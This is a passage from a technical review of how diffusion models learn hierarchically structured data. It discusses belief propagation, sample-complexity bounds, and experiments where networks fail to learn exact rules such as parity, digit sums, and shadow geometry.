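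### Denoising when the rules are known

When the rules are known, an algorithm called belief propagation computes the ideal denoiser exactly. It starts by using each noisy symbol to assign probabilities to that symbol's original value. An upward pass combines these, level by level, into probabilities for the hidden symbols. A downward pass then brings information from the rest of the string back to each visible symbol.

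Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, approximate the upward pass by averaging over random rules. Suppose that the correct symbols on one level each have probability $p$, so that a whole group of $s$ is correct with probability $q = p^s$. Of the other $mv - 1$ valid groups, a share $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ belongs to the same hidden symbol. The correct symbols on the next level up then have probability

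$$p' = \frac{q + r f\,(1-q)}{q + f\,(1-q)}.$$

The small case has a threshold at $p \approx 0.26$. Starting from $p = 0.5$ at the bottom, the probability rises to 0.59, 0.70, 0.80 and finally 0.88 at the top, because neighbouring symbols help correct each other's errors. Starting from $p = 0.2$, it falls to 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, and with more levels it would approach 1/16, the level of pure guessing. In a deep tree, a small increase in noise can therefore make the top symbol unrecoverable while many of the visible symbols survive. The threshold exists only if $sf$ is below 1 (here it is 0.5).

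A U-Net resembles belief propagation. Shrinking the image corresponds to the upward pass, building it up again corresponds to the downward pass, and direct connections link the two at each size. *U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) proves that a slightly modified U-Net can approximate belief propagation in a related class of tree models. In a simple case, about $d^8/\varepsilon^6$ samples are enough for a root-mean-square denoising error of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate. This bound is polynomial in $d$, but for $d = 6400$, $d^8$ alone is about $3 \times 10^{30}$, which is far too large to explain generalisation in practice.

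The bound also assumes that the parts of a hidden symbol are independent once the symbol is known. This excludes the random hierarchy model, where each rule picks a whole group of parts at once. The bound further assumes that training finds the lowest loss. Mei points out that earlier work found hierarchical data exponentially hard to learn when it lacks correlations. The bound doesn't account for this difficulty because it leaves out optimisation.

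### Signs of a hierarchy in photographs and text

If photographs have a similar structure, there should be a noise level at which the class of an image changes while many of its parts persist. Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and let a diffusion model remove it. They then compared each result with the original using a separate image classifier, whose early layers respond to local features and whose last layer represents the class.

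About halfway through the noising steps, the similarity in the last layer dropped sharply. In the early layers it declined gradually, and after the drop it was higher there than in the last layer. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. In another, the headlights of a car became the armrests of a sofa. These results contradict an earlier view that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. Sclocchi and colleagues also show that mixtures of Gaussians, which have classes but no hierarchy of parts, do not reproduce the pattern.

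Favero and colleagues looked for the predicted order of learning in real data. They trained a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Until the model had seen about 70 million tokens, the tokens it generated were uncorrelated at every distance. After that, correlations appeared over longer and longer distances. At a billion tokens the text had plausible phrases but no coherent sentences, and at 10 billion it stayed coherent over longer stretches. The model saw each passage only once, so the improvement reflects more data as well as longer training.

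A U-Net with 120 million parameters was trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. It first produced textures, then vague shapes, and after about a million training images, recognisable parts that didn't yet form consistent scenes. A comparison using the layers of an image classifier showed that the generated images matched real photographs in local features first and in more abstract features later.

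This order is evidence against the linear theory as a full account of training, since that theory predicts that models learn broad patterns of light and dark before fine texture. It is weaker evidence for a tree structure, because coherence would also grow from short to long distances in any data where distant parts depend on each other more weakly than close ones. Neither experiment tested how the required number of samples depends on $d$, which is what matters for the curse of dimensionality.

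### Is the tree a good model of a photograph?

Nobody has measured $m$, $s$ or $L$ for photographs, and the predicted number of samples depends heavily on them. If every hidden symbol in a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels expands into a block of four, then $d = 4096$, $s = 4$ and $L = 6$, and learning all the rules takes about $v m^7$ samples. That is 16,384 times $v$ for $m = 4$, 268 million times $v$ for $m = 16$, and 4.4 trillion times $v$ for $m = 64$. All three numbers grow polynomially with the size of the image, but only the first could be close to the 100,000 images used in the face experiment.

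A fixed tree also does not match some simple facts about images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar wherever they are, but in the 16-symbol string, the neighbouring symbols 8 and 9 are connected only through the top symbol. According to Sclocchi and colleagues, studies that broke images down into waves at several scales found that the dependencies did not form a tree, although this may be due to the choice of waves.

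Recent work relaxes the assumption of a fixed tree for symbols, but not yet for pixels. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) mixes rules that produce two symbols with rules that produce three, so the tree varies between strings and their lengths range from $2^L$ to $3^L$.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, analyse text diffusion models on mixtures of $R$ trees of unknown shape. Here every position in a string of length $d$ has a hidden state with $J$ possible values, and each state depends on that of its parent in the tree. If $J$ is not too large, a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ takes about

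$$n \approx \frac{d^2 R J v}{\varepsilon}$$

samples, up to logarithms, provided that the sampler doesn't fill in too many positions at once. For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, a single tree and 100 hidden states, a divergence of 1 nat takes about 50 billion sequences, compared with $10^{470}$ possible ones. The transformer needs no information about the trees, but the theorem again assumes that training finds the lowest loss, this time among sparse networks of a suitable size.

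### Rules that networks fail to learn

The account of learning by context depends on correlations between small groups of symbols, but some simple rules create no such correlations. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained a U-Net on pictures of 16 parentheses, with an even number of left ones and an even number of right ones. Any 15 of the parentheses look like independent coin flips, so the rule can be detected only from all 16 together. The network soon drew clean parentheses, but to the end of training only half of its outputs obeyed the rule, the rate expected by chance.

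Someone who knows that the rule concerns whether some set of positions contains an even number of left parentheses can usually identify it by linear algebra from about 20 valid strings. The network had more than 1,600 strings. So a diffusion model may fail to learn a distribution even if the distribution has a short description and can be learned from few samples in principle.

In a second test, each picture contained four handwritten digits, and the two in the top row had the same sum as the two in the bottom row. Lu and colleagues withheld 200 of the 670 valid combinations from training. About 90% of a transformer's outputs and 20.6% of a U-Net's obeyed the rule, but fewer than 0.5% of either model's outputs were valid combinations that were not in the training set. When denoising a digit, the U-Net relied mostly on that digit's region. The transformer began to use the other digits only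 when it started to memorise.

Lu and colleagues attribute these failures to the independence of any two symbols. This independence holds for the parentheses but not for the digits. If all valid combinations are equally likely, a 0 at the top left occurs with a 0 below it ten times as often as with a 9. The absence of new combinations is also weaker evidence of failure than the U-Net's invalid sums, which break the rule that every training example follows. A model that reproduced its training distribution perfectly would never generate the withheld combinations either.

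Correlated features can also be hard to learn when the relation between them is exact. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained a U-Net on 4,000 simple drawings of a sun, a pole and its shadow. In 2,000 generated drawings, the sun and the shadow were on the same side of the pole only once. But the length of the shadow matched the height of the sun only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. For two circles whose radii should have had a ratio of $\sqrt 2$, the $R^2$ was 0.57. The overall conclusion did not change with datasets of up to 40,000 images, higher resolution or transformers.

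Han and colleagues blame the training objective and prove that a two-layer network keeps a constant error on such a rule. But their network processes each patch of the image separately, so it couldn't represent a relation between two patches whatever the objective. Their formula for the exact score obeys the rule. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem and suggest that networks learn the approximate relation long before the exact one.

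Diffusion models can learn some exact properties of a whole image when the training images are labelled with them. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on images of two to seven circles, giving the models the number of circles as an input. The models always drew the right number within this range. When asked for 0, 1, 8 or 9 circles, they succeeded 52.5% of the time on average, but this varied widely between training runs. The best of eight existing text-to-image models drew the requested number of objects 58% of the time. Some such errors may arise during sampling. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines how the number of steps, the starting noise and the type of solver affect how often models draw the wrong number of objects.

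Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not measurably improve performance outside the range. For combinations of properties, such as colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues found that many combinations with few images each worked better than few combinations with many images each. Extra images of familiar combinations add little information about the missing ones, so $n$ alone doesn't determine how well a model recombines parts.
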